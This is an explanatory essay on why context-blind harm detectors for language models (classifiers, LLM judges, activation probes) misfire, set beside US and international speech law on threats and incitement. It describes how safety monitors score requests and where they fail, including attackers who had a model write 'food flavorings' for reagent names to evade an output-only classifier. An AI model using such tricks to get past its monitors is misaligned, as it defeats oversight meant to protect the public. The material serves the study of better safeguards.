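# Why context-blind harm detectors misfire, and what speech law shows about context and intent

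## What does a harm detector see, and what counts as a misfire?

A harm detector is an automated system that scores a request, a reply or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, use these detectors to stop people from getting help with weapons, computer break-ins or violence. A detector has to produce its score within seconds, usually from the words alone.

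The words of a message are often not enough to show whether it is harmful. A man might send "I am going to kill you" to a friend who has just beaten him at cards, a newspaper might quote it in a trial report, and another man might send it at two in the morning to the woman who left him in March. The first is a joke, the second is news reporting, and the third may be a crime, but a system that receives only the sentence must give all three the same score. To tell them apart, it would need to know who is speaking, to whom, whether the words are a quotation, and what has happened between the people involved. Even knowing that the message went to a former partner would not be enough, since two people who parted as friends may quote film lines to each other.

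A detector is context-blind when it decides from topic or wording alone, without the facts that affect whether the words do harm. It can stop the card player when it is strict enough to catch the third message, or miss the third message when it is loose enough to let the card player through.

### The kinds of detector

The simplest harm detector is a text classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score text. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma sort prompts and replies into a list of unsafe categories. According to *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), most safety classifiers treat harm as a property of the user's input, so they have to reject any prompt that could lead any model to produce something harmful. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, generates training examples from written rules. Its *Next-generation Constitutional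 Classifiers* gives the example of a rule set that allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

A language model can also act as judge without special training. The operator writes a prompt that sets out the policy, adds the user's text and asks for a verdict. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats the model and its prompt together as one function that returns 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass", so rewording the prompt gives a different detector. But checking every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

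The main argument for activation probes is that they need very little extra computation. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The model produces these anyway, so the only added work is running a small classifier that reads them and returns a score for harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters attached to a model with hundreds of billions. The probe gives a new score at every token, so it can raise an alarm halfway through a reply. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that probes have been deployed in the public versions of Gemini, and OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

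Operators often use the probe only for a first screening. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, a low score lets the request pass, a high score counts as harmful, and anything in between goes to a prompted language model. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm that is passed to the second model uses some extra computing, but the user may never notice it.

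Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual assumption that a behaviour such as refusing corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so adding that direction should bring the behaviour out and removing it should suppress it. Adding a refusal direction to every request would make a product useless, so several methods steer selectively. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes one, CAST, that analyses the pattern of activations to decide whether to apply refusal steering. Such a method contains a detector and will misfire whenever that detector does. Probes and steering are both internal-state interventions, meaning safety measures that read or change a model's activations.

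### From activations to a score

A linear probe is the simplest probe. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, builds one by running a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through a language model and recording the activations at one layer. Each request yields one list of numbers per token. Schwarz combines these into a single list, z, by keeping the largest value across all tokens at each position in the list. Schwarz then averages the z lists for each set of requests and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction v, which points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one.

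To score a new request, the probe multiplies its z by v, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

s = v · z

If s exceeds the threshold, the detector blocks or flags the request.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the harmful requests average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with z = (2, 4) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, and another with z = (3, 2) scores 3.4. With a threshold of 4, the detector blocks the first request and passes the second.

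Other designs differ mostly in how they find v and how they combine tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains the weights, converts the score into a probability, and averages over a sliding window of tokens so that one odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

The direction v reflects whatever separates the two training sets. If the harmful examples are full of malware and the harmless ones are full of recipes, v may capture the subject of a request as much as its harmfulness. The formula also doesn't set the threshold. Schwarz sets it at the fifth percentile of scores from a fresh batch of harmful requests, so that about 95% of them score above it. This method uses only harmful requests. The number of harmless requests that also score above the threshold depends on who uses the system and what they ask.

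### Why the text does not settle the label

Schwarz puts the difficulty in one relation:

H = h(T, I, C)

H is the label, harmful or harmless, under some policy. T is the text of the request, I the intent behind it, and C the surrounding facts, such as the person's role, the target and whether anyone authorised the work. The formula separates the wording of a request from the other things that decide whether answering it does harm. Schwarz does not estimate h from data. In Schwarz's example, one person analyses a malicious program during an authorised response to a break-in, and another adapts it to deploy against somebody else. Both requests can use the same technical vocabulary, but they call for opposite decisions.

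A detector whose only input is T therefore cannot separate two requests that share the same T. This applies to probes as well as text classifiers, because a model computes its activations from the text it is given, so they cannot contain a fact about the user that the text neither states nor hints at. A probe may still make better use of the hints that are there. There can be many, since people say what they are doing and why, and earlier messages affect the meaning of later ones. Anthropic describes attackers who had a model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents. A classifier given only the reply did not flag it, but one that was also given the user's side of the conversation could work out the substitution. T can be a single line or a long exchange, and a longer T may reveal more of I and C. That information may be false, since anyone can type "I am authorised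 to do this."

The labels that detectors learn from have the same gap. Alfano and colleagues count dual-use techniques, which serve both attack and defence, as harmful only when the purpose is offensive or malicious. This is a condition on I, but their labels come from a language model that reads the conversation, so the labeller, like the detector, has to infer the purpose from T. When the model's answers don't settle the purpose, the passage gets no label, and the probe learns nothing directly from the passages on which a reader would most want help.

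### Two errors, one threshold

Over-blocking means stopping a harmless request, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a detector stops. Under-blocking means letting a harmful request through, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches. For a given set of scores, a single threshold determines both error rates. Lowering it catches more harmful requests and can stop more harmless ones, but never fewer.

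Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic says that the computer-security safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 include a safety margin, a band of requests that are probably harmless but that it blocks anyway to miss fewer harmful ones. Penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission, falls outside even that margin, in a category that the company expected to block outright until it could better limit access to trustworthy users. Anthropic says that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in its context, namely who is doing the work and under what authorisation. When the safeguards block a tester with a signed contract, the policy is working as designed, but this is still over-blocking because the request was harmless.

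"Blocking" can also be milder than a refusal. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the system passes the request to a less capable model, which answers it (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it is easy to read too much into it, because it depends only on the order of the scores, while blocking depends on whether each score passes a threshold. Suppose a probe's threshold is 4, and in live use every harmful request scores between 8 and 9 and every harmless one between 5 and 6. The AUROC is 1, but the detector blocks every request. Medical statisticians have separate terms for the two properties. *The harm of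 class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* calls the ability to rank cases discrimination and the reliability of the predictions themselves calibration.

Moving the threshold to 7 would fix that probe, but overlapping scores are a harder problem. For example, a probe might score two matched pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic in similar wording. In the malware pair, the harmful request scores 9 and the legitimate one 7, while in the fraud pair they score 5 and 3. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold gets all four requests right, because any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the legitimate malware request. Schwarz found this kind of overlap in probes on five open models.

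A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the low false-positive rates where companies operate. Suppose one harmless request in a hundred scores above every harmful one, and the other ninety-nine score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.99, but the detector can't catch any harmful request without also flagging that top 1% of harmless ones. A company that can accept only one false alarm per thousand harmless requests would therefore catch nothing. To account for this, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use a version of AUROC that weighs performance at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale.

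### When harm is rare

Even a well-placed threshold produces mostly false alarms if dangerous conversations are rare enough. Suppose 10 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. On average, it will raise about 10 true alarms and 500 false ones, so about one alarm in fifty is real.

The 10 and the 99% are hypothetical. The 0.05% is the rate at which Anthropic says its newer system refused harmless queries during a month of traffic. The technical paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gives the same figure as the share of all traffic that the system flagged while running in the background. These two rates are nearly equal when so little of the traffic is harmful. At 0.38%, Anthropic's figure for the earlier version, there would be 3,800 false alarms.

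Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would by then have stopped checking them. Catching more intruders hardly helps because harmless records so far outnumber the rest, so the false-alarm rate has to fall. In the chatbot example, it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for even half the alarms to be real.

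An average error rate also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose that 1,000 of the million conversations come from security professionals, and that all 500 false alarms occur in those conversations. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but half of the group's conversations trigger an alarm. Some concentration of this kind is likely whenever a detector responds to topic, because the people whose vocabulary most resembles an attacker's are often those who defend against attacks.

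A false alarm is a nuisance if it slightly weakens an answer, but much more serious if it leads to a police report. Courts have dealt with the same ambiguity for much longer, and when they judge threats and incitement, they consider the speaker's state of mind and the occasion as well as the wording. The question for AI companies is whether an internal-state intervention can capture such distinctions, or whether it will keep blocking malware analysts while letting through harmful requests that are innocently worded.

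## How do American courts tell threats and incitement from protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from punishing most speech, including speech that praises violence or calls for breaking the law. A few categories are unprotected, and two of them, incitement and true threats, bear directly on harm detectors. Incitement is speech that urges others to act unlawfully, and a true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence. The amendment binds only governments, so a company may block speech that the government could not punish. Still, American judges have spent a century working out which facts distinguish dangerous speech from speech that only sounds dangerous.

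### Incitement: aim, timing and likelihood

In the early twentieth century, the Supreme Court let states punish words for their general tendency. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), it upheld the conviction of a socialist who had handed out a manifesto calling for strikes and class action. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Incitement to Imminent Lawless Action* calls the Court's test "bad tendency". A judge could apply it by reading only the manifesto. Justice Holmes dissented, arguing that the manifesto "had no chance of starting a present conflagration", which a judge can't determine without considering the people who received it.

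The Court eventually adopted something like Holmes's view in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had talked at a Klan meeting about the possibility of "revengeance", and Ohio had convicted him under a law against advocating violence for political ends. The justices unanimously overturned the conviction. They ruled that a state may punish advocacy of force or law-breaking only when the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it, as quoted in the University of Baltimore's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*.

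That rule has three parts, and the prosecution needs all of them:

- **Aim.** The speaker has to be trying to bring the unlawful act about. A newsreader who repeats an agitator's words to an angry city is not.
- **Imminence.** The act has to be close at hand. A preacher who tells thousands of devoted followers to rise up one day, when the time is ripe, is on the safe side of the line.
- **Likelihood.** The audience has to be likely to do it. Someone may sincerely want a riot within the hour and still be talking to three pensioners at a bus stop.

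The justices have never defined imminence in hours or likelihood as a percentage, but they have settled where courts should look. In the formula that Schwarz uses for detectors, aim depends on the speaker's intent, while likelihood and most of imminence depend on the surrounding facts. The text can offer clues to all three but seldom settles any of them.

*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) arose from an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University, where 100 to 150 people moved into a public street and blocked traffic. The sheriff and his deputies walked up the street to clear it, and the demonstrators in their path moved to the kerbs. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Gregory Hess was standing off the street when the sheriff heard him swear loudly and immediately arrested him. Both sides later agreed that Hess had said, with an expletive, that the demonstrators would take the street "later" or "again",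 but they never settled which word he used.

Hess had announced that a crowd that had just broken the law would do so again, and the Indiana courts treated this as incitement. The trial judge found that he had meant to stir the crowd to further lawlessness and was likely to succeed, according to the summary in the official U.S. Reports (1973). The Supreme Court reversed. Witnesses had said that Hess was not addressing anyone in particular and was no louder than the people around him, and the justices reasoned that if he was talking to nobody, he could hardly be urging anybody to act. They also found no evidence that he intended, or was likely to cause, imminent disorder. In a passage that appears in Counsel Stack's *Hess v. Indiana*, they rejected the bad tendency test, refusing to let Indiana punish the words for a "tendency to lead to violence".

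A text classifier would have had access to at most one of the facts that cleared Hess, the word "later", and to none of them if he said "again".

The language in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) was much rougher. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants in 1966. In 1969 Charles Evers, a leader of the civil-rights organisation NAACP, told an audience that if anyone was caught going into the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued for their lost business and won in the Mississippi courts, but the Supreme Court overturned the judgment. Evers's speeches as a whole mostly urged Black citizens to unite and use their economic power, and the justices thought that a speaker in such a cause must be free to use strong language.

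The justices also considered whether violence followed the speeches. The violence in the record came weeks or months after an earlier speech, in 1966, and the trial judge had found none after the 1969 speech. The justices wrote that if violence had followed promptly, Evers's liability would have been a substantial question. A court judging the likelihood of violence years later can check whether any occurred, but a detector has to guess, as did anyone in the church that day.

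This test has a gap that matters a good deal for chatbots. A person who calmly explains how to commit a crime may not be urging anyone to commit it, let alone to commit it soon. Courts address such instructions in a separate line of cases.

### Threats: a joke about the President

Someone who makes a threat announces violence instead of calling on others to commit it, and the harm starts as soon as the recipient is afraid. The law therefore does not require the violence to be imminent or likely. The speaker does not have to intend to carry out the threat, either. Courts must decide whether the words convey a serious intention and what the speaker understood about how they would sound.

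In 1966, eighteen-year-old Robert Watts told a small group at a rally near the Washington Monument that he had been called for his army physical and was not going. He said that if they ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was "L.B.J.", President Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the President. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, calling the remark political hyperbole. The Court relied on the setting, the remark's conditional wording, and the listeners' laughter.

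Conditional wording is a poor rule of thumb outside that case. "If you testify, I'll kill you" is also conditional, and it is clearly a threat. Its condition puts pressure on the recipient, who can avoid the violence by obeying. Watts's condition was something he had just sworn would never happen. A detector could learn to notice the word "if", and with more of the speech it could perhaps learn to distinguish the two uses, but it would miss the laughter unless someone had noted it in the transcript.

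In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Justice Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that the word "true" in "true threat" excludes statements such as "I am going to kill you for showing up late".

### Virginia's shortcut

*Virginia v. Black* (2003) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on a keyword filter, with a burning cross in place of a keyword.

Virginia had made it a felony to burn a cross in public, or on someone else's property, with the intent of intimidating a person or group. The statute also made any such burning "prima facie evidence" of that intent, meaning evidence that is enough unless rebutted. Virginia's standard jury instruction was that the burning, "by itself, is sufficient evidence from which you may infer the required intent".

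The Court considered two very different events together, both described in the full opinions on FindLaw. In August 1998, Barry Black led a Klan rally of 25 to 30 people in an open field in Carroll County. The owner had given permission and was there. At the end, the group circled a cross 25 to 30 feet tall, more than 300 yards from the road, and set it on fire while "Amazing Grace" played over loudspeakers. Three months earlier, in Virginia Beach, Richard Elliott, Jonathan O'Mara and a third person had driven a truck onto James Jubilee's lawn, planted a cross and tried to burn it. Jubilee, who was Black, had moved in next door to Elliott four months before and had asked Elliott's mother about gunfire from behind the house. He found the partly burned cross the next morning, about twenty feet from his home, and "didn't know what would be the next phase".

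The two cross burnings are a matched pair of the kind researchers now build to test detectors. The same symbol was used once in a ceremony among believers and once as a message to a neighbour. The pair isn't perfectly matched, because the ceremony was frightening too. A speaker at Black's rally said he would love to take a rifle and shoot Black people at random, and a woman watching from her in-laws' lawn testified that the talk had scared her. The prosecution still had to show that Black had burned the cross to intimidate someone.

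A majority of the Court agreed that Virginia could ban cross burning done with intent to intimidate, but split on the second sentence of the statute. Justice O'Connor, writing for herself and three others, found that sentence unconstitutional as the jury instruction had interpreted it. The rule did not distinguish a cross burned at a rally from one burned on a neighbour's lawn, a cross aimed at one person from one burned before a group of like-minded people, or a burning with the landowner's consent from one without it. She wrote that it "ignores all of the contextual factors" needed to tell whether a particular burning was meant to intimidate, and added, "The First Amendment does not permit such a shortcut." The Court threw out Black's conviction and sent the other two cases back to Virginia.

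Only four justices joined that passage, so it is a plurality opinion and carries less weight than a majority's. Of the other five, however, only Justice Thomas defended the provision. He argued that it only permitted an inference of intent, which the jury could reject, and that the jury still had to find intent beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Souter, joined by two colleagues, thought the whole statute unconstitutional and warned that the provision could push juries towards conviction where the evidence of intent was weak. Justice Scalia disagreed with O'Connor mainly about the remedy.

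Thomas's objection is a good one, and it makes detectors look worse beside Virginia's rule. A jury could still hear about the field, the owner's permission and the hymn, whereas a filter that blocks text for containing a certain word does so without anyone considering the context. The Virginia Supreme Court had also said that a burning with no other evidence of intent would be enough for arrest and prosecution, so the rule affected people well before any jury met.

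The comparison is also limited because refusing a request is much less serious than convicting someone of a felony. O'Connor never suggested that a burning cross is irrelevant to intent, and it is strong evidence, especially on a stranger's lawn at night. She objected to treating it as a substitute for all the other evidence. Her criticism doesn't apply to a detector that uses an alarming word as a reason to look more closely.

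### Counterman and the speaker's state of mind

After *Black*, lawyers disagreed about whether the First Amendment itself requires proof of the speaker's state of mind. The Court could have answered that question in *Elonis v. United States* (2015). Anthony Elonis had posted violent verses on Facebook, some of them about his estranged wife, and said they were art and therapy. A jury convicted him after the judge instructed it that he was guilty if a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts as threats. The justices reversed the conviction based on their reading of the federal threats statute, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains, and did not decide the constitutional question.

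They reached it eight years later. From 2014 to 2016 Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer in Colorado, C. W., whom he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Some messages suggested that he was watching her ("Was that you in the white Jeep?"), and a few were openly hostile ("You're not being good for human relations. Die."). She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado's courts applied an objective test, which asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a jury convicted him.

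The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside by seven votes to two. Five of the seven justices, in an opinion by Kagan, held that the state must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would see his words as threatening violence.

Lawyers rank a speaker's possible states of mind by how blameworthy they are. For example, a man might write to a colleague, "I know where you park." If he wants to frighten her, he acts with purpose. If that isn't his aim but he is practically certain the message will frighten her, he acts with knowledge. If he realizes she may well take it as a threat and sends it anyway, he is reckless. If he never realizes this, though most people would have, he is negligent. Since *Counterman*, the First Amendment has allowed punishment for threats made with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, but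 not for threats made negligently.

In Kagan's reasoning, whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, not on what the speaker was thinking. The speaker's mental state is a separate requirement, added to protect lawful speech, because people who fear a mistaken prosecution may keep quiet when they have every right to speak. Kagan stopped at recklessness because each stricter standard would let more blameworthy people go free and, she presumed, protect less and less additional speech. Incitement requires intent, a stricter standard, because it is "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy, which the Court had failed to protect in the *Gitlow* years.

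Justice Sotomayor agreed that the state must prove something about the speaker's state of mind, but she didn't think recklessness should be enough for threats in general. Her concurrence argued that a true threat has always been an intentional one. *Black* had defined true threats as statements where the speaker "means to communicate" a serious intent to do violence, and the old English and American threat laws, as she read them, also required intent. She thought that under the recklessness rule, a prosecutor who couldn't prove intent to incite could charge the same speech as a threat, since speech that incites a crowd against someone will usually frighten that person too. In her view, *Claiborne Hardware* would have had the opposite result under this rule, because Evers must have been aware of some risk that people would find his words threatening.

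That last argument is a little hasty, because under Kagan's rule recklessness is not enough by itself, and the words must first be a true threat in their setting. One can read the 1982 decision as holding that Evers's speech, taken as a whole, was never a true threat. (Justice Gorsuch, who joined most of the concurrence, did not join the part about *Claiborne*.) But a Mississippi jury would then have had to decide how the speech sounded in its setting, and Sotomayor's worry is about juries. They judge by their own sense of how people talk, and she expected this to hurt speakers on the political fringe and members of religious and cultural minorities most.

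Justice Barrett, joined by Thomas, would have kept Colorado's objective test. She thought that context already did the job for which the majority wanted a mental element. The test for a threat, as she described it, is how the words would strike a reasonable listener who knows the "entire factual context". Colorado gives its juries five things to consider:

1. the statement's place in a wider exchange, including surrounding events
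2. the medium or platform and its conventions
3. the manner of delivery, such as whether it was anonymous, private or public
4. the relationship between speaker and recipient
5. how the intended or foreseeable recipient reacted

Human-rights bodies use a comparable list, the Rabat test, for incitement to hatred. A detector would often lack the information needed to apply Colorado's list. Its operator knows the platform and may have some of the exchange, but seldom knows the relationship between the parties. When a user asks a chatbot to help word a message to an ex-wife, the fifth item, the recipient's reaction, does not exist yet because she hasn't read the message.

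Suppose a volunteer firefighter means to text a colleague about a training exercise, "We're going to burn that house down", but sends it to a stranger by mistake. The stranger may be terrified, but a listener who knew the full context would not be, so Barrett's test clears the firefighter without any inquiry into his state of mind. The test does not clear a speaker who fails to realise that his words are threatening even in full context. Barrett accepts that result, and thinks the majority's rule, which requires such awareness, is worse for people who receive threats. A delusional speaker may lack the awareness, a devious one can deny having had it, and a lucky one may leave no evidence either way. She added that because the holding interprets the Constitution, it also applies in civil cases, such as when a frightened wife seeks a restraining order.

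The justices also disagreed about what *Black* had decided. Sotomayor read it as a case about intent. Barrett read it as a case about context, and summarized the plurality's reasoning as the claim that no one can reliably tell true threats from protected speech while ignoring context. Kagan's majority sided with Barrett on this point. The disagreement hardly matters for a detector, because a rule that considers only the symbol fails on both readings.

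Juries can also apply the majority's rule without direct access to a speaker's thoughts. As Sotomayor notes, quoting an older decision, they judge knowledge and intent every day from words and conduct alone. In Counterman's case, each time C. W. blocked him, she signaled that she didn't want his messages. A jury can consider evidence of such conduct, which a detector usually lacks.

### Was it a stalking case?

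Many of Counterman's messages, such as "Good morning sweetheart" and "I am going to the store would you like anything?", would pass any filter that read them one at a time. They became frightening because a stranger sent hundreds of them over two years and kept writing each time the recipient blocked him.

Sotomayor made this the main ground for her separate opinion. Colorado had charged Counterman under a stalking statute, for repeated unwanted contact that caused serious distress. The law of true threats developed around single utterances, where the words are the whole offence. Punishing those raises harder free speech questions than punishing repeated contact. She would have held that recklessness was "amply sufficient" for stalking, without deciding the standard for other threats cases. Smolla's (2023) law review article on the case also begins with stalking and the singer's own story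 before turning to threats doctrine.

Against this criticism, Colorado had no evidence, beyond Counterman's own claims, that he had ever followed or watched C. W., and it proposed to bring only the messages to trial. The state courts had also treated the case as one about true threats from the start. Even so, the criticism seems right about which facts caused the harm. The Court wrote a rule for every threat in the country, including a single remark by a stranger online, in a case where no one message explains C. W.'s fear. A detector that scores each message separately makes the same mistake of judging messages one at a time. Here it would under-block, because it might catch "Die" but would pass nearly everything else he sent.

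### One sentence, five settings

In the table, the firefighter's sentence, "We're going to burn that house down", stays the same and only the circumstances change. The results are what the tests imply, as no court has decided these cases.

| Setting | What decides it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A woman says it to her husband as they look at the kitchen they have spent a year renovating | Seriousness: neither of them takes it as a plan | Protected |
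| A speaker says it at a public meeting about an empty mansion 200 miles away, and nobody sets out | Imminence and likelihood are missing | Protected advocacy |
| A man shouts it to a furious crowd at the gate, hands round petrol and waves them forward | Aim, imminence and likelihood are all present | Incitement |
| A man texts it to his former partner, who lives there and has blocked him twice | She reads it as serious, and he knows that she may | True threat, punishable |
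| A delusional man texts it to a stranger whom he believes to be his wife and in on the joke | She reads it as serious, but he is unaware of the risk | A threat, but not punishable after *Counterman* |

The third row shows Sotomayor's concern that prosecutors could use a threat charge to avoid proving the intent that incitement requires. If a family is inside the house, the shout is also a threat to them, and a prosecutor who charged it that way would need to prove only recklessness. Barrett and the majority disagree on the last row, because the delusional man could be convicted under her objective test.

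A detector that receives the surrounding conversation along with the sentence might get the first row right, and perhaps the fourth. The second and third depend on where a crowd is standing, which the conversation may not show.

### The "86 47" prosecution

The most prominent current test of these rules concerns a photograph that James Comey, the former director of the FBI, posted on Instagram in May 2025. It showed seashells arranged on a North Carolina beach to read "86 47", with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk." Donald Trump is the 47th president, and "eighty-six" is old restaurant slang for throwing a customer out or striking an item off the menu. Some people also use it to mean killing. Comey took the post down the same day and said he had assumed the shells were a political message and had not known anyone connected the numbers with violence.

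*Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the Secret Service, the FBI and the Justice Department investigated for eleven months, and that a grand jury indicted Comey on two felony charges in the spring of 2026. It was the government's second attempt to prosecute him. A court had dismissed the earlier case, according to CBS News' *Comey indicted again on charges stemming from Instagram post*.

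On the first step of Kagan's analysis, prosecutors have to persuade a jury that the photograph conveyed a serious intention to commit violence. That looks hard, because the slang has an ordinary peaceful meaning, the post went to the public at large, and it doesn't mention anything that Comey or anyone else was going to do. On the second step, they have to show that he was at least aware of a substantial risk that people would read it as a threat and posted it anyway. If jurors believe what he said when he took it down, he was negligent at worst. His career, which the image doesn't show, could count for either side, and prosecutors might argue that a man who ran the FBI knows better than most how threats against presidents sound.

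In July Comey asked the court to throw out the charges, arguing that the post was political speech and not a threat, the Associated Press reported in *Comey says seashells post was political speech* (2026). On September 25 Judge Louise Flanagan moved the arraignment and trial into 2027 without ruling on his motions to dismiss, according to Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027* (2026). A month later the true-threat question was still undecided. Roberts found the prosecution's case comical but thought it might well go to trial anyway. In the second part of the analysis, Roberts notes that two of the pending motions could open the government's investigation to scrutiny before a trial.

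## How do human-rights law and other countries weigh speaker, audience and reach?

American courts mostly allow hateful speech unless it threatens somebody or is about to cause a crime. International law requires states to prohibit some of it. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, applies this duty to advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Inciting people to discriminate is enough, even if no violence occurs.

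A government that dislikes a minority can do a lot of damage with wording like that. In 2011 the UN's human rights office, OHCHR, held workshops on four continents about how countries were using their incitement laws. In October 2012 experts met in Rabat, Morocco, to agree on recommendations. Their Rabat Plan of Action, the appendix to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), contains a six-part test for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime.

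### The six parts of the Rabat test

Suppose someone posts "Time we cleaned out Mill Street", and most of the people who live on Mill Street are recent immigrants. A court using the test would ask about six things:

1. **Context.** What was going on when the post appeared? Local news might show that somebody had firebombed a house there the week before, or that the council was running a litter campaign.
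2. **Speaker.** How much weight does the author carry with the people reading? It matters whether he is the mayor, a preacher or a teenager nobody has heard of.
3. **Intent.** Did the author mean to stir up hatred? Earlier posts and private messages might show it. Recklessness and negligence fall short, and so does merely circulating material.
4. **Content and form.** How direct and provocative are the words, and what style and arguments does the author use? This is the one part that the text itself answers.
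5. **Extent.** How public was the post, how many people saw it, how often did the author repeat it, and did the readers have the means to act on it? View counts and privacy settings help here.
6. **Likelihood, including imminence.** Was there a reasonable probability that the post would move people to act against the residents, by a fairly direct route? Nobody has to have acted yet.

The plan itself only proposes the six parts, but according to later documents, a statement must fulfil all of them before it amounts to a crime. These documents are a summary sheet, *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"*, and the UN's detailed guidance on hate speech, which the Carter Center quotes.

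That rules out averaging scores across the parts. Suppose a moderator gives the Mill Street post ten out of ten on every part except intent, where it gets zero. The average is above eight, yet the post is not a crime on the cumulative reading. In a detector that returns a single number, strong wording can make up for missing intent in the same way.

It isn't obvious what "fulfilling" some of the parts means, though. Intent is either there or not, but every statement has a speaker and a context, and the plan doesn't say how prominent the speaker or how tense the context has to be.

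Rabat is about as strict on intent as *Brandenburg*, and stricter than *Counterman*, which accepts recklessness for threats. Speech that falls short of Rabat's test may still be harmful. The plan distinguishes between speech that is a crime, speech that may justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and speech that deserves no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. ARTICLE 19's *Prohibiting incitement* calls for a strict six-part assessment in every incitement case.

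### One broadcast, two verdicts

The European Court of Human Rights weighed several of these factors long before the Rabat meeting. In July 1985 the Danish public broadcaster showed a short film about the Greenjackets, a group of racist young people in Copenhagen. Jens Olaf Jersild, a journalist, had interviewed three of them for five to six hours and cut the recording to a few minutes. On air they called Black people and foreign workers animals, and described throwing paint in an immigrant's face. Danish courts convicted the three of making degrading racist statements and Jersild of aiding and abetting them. They fined Jersild 1,000 kroner.

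The Danish judges had a reasonable case for convicting Jersild. He had sought the group out, knew that racist remarks were likely, encouraged them and kept the crude ones in the broadcast. His employer had paid for some of the beer. The offence also covered only statements made in public or meant for a wide circle of people, so the youths' remarks would hardly have been punishable without Jersild's broadcast.

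Jersild complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, and won by twelve votes to seven in *Case of Jersild v. Denmark* (1994). The majority noted that the presenter had introduced the film as part of a public debate about racism, said that it would look at the mentality of the people involved, and called them extremists. Jersild had brought up their criminal records and answered one of them by pointing out that many Black people held important jobs. The programme was serious and meant for a well-informed audience. Taken as a whole, the majority thought, the item could not objectively have appeared to be spreading racist views. Nobody disputed that Jersild's purpose was not racist, but the Danish courts did not seem to have taken this into account.

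The majority had no doubt that the youths' remarks were unprotected. The youths therefore committed a crime by making them, while the man who broadcast them was protected as a journalist.

Much of the evidence that distinguished them was in the programme. A detector given the whole transcript would at least have had the introduction and the rebuttal, while one that scored each passage separately would have processed mostly racist abuse. Neither would have had information about the audience.

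Seven judges disagreed, objecting to the film's possible effect on its audience. Four of them, who had also seen the film, thought that neither the text nor the pictures made it clear that such remarks were intolerable, and that some viewers might have found support for their prejudices. They asked how the people whose humanity the youths had denied must have felt. In their view, a journalist's good intentions were not enough, especially when he had provoked the remarks himself. A company that exempts quotation and reporting from its detector has to accept some risk that racist viewers will find support for their views in a clip, whatever the editor meant by it.

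### Denial in another country

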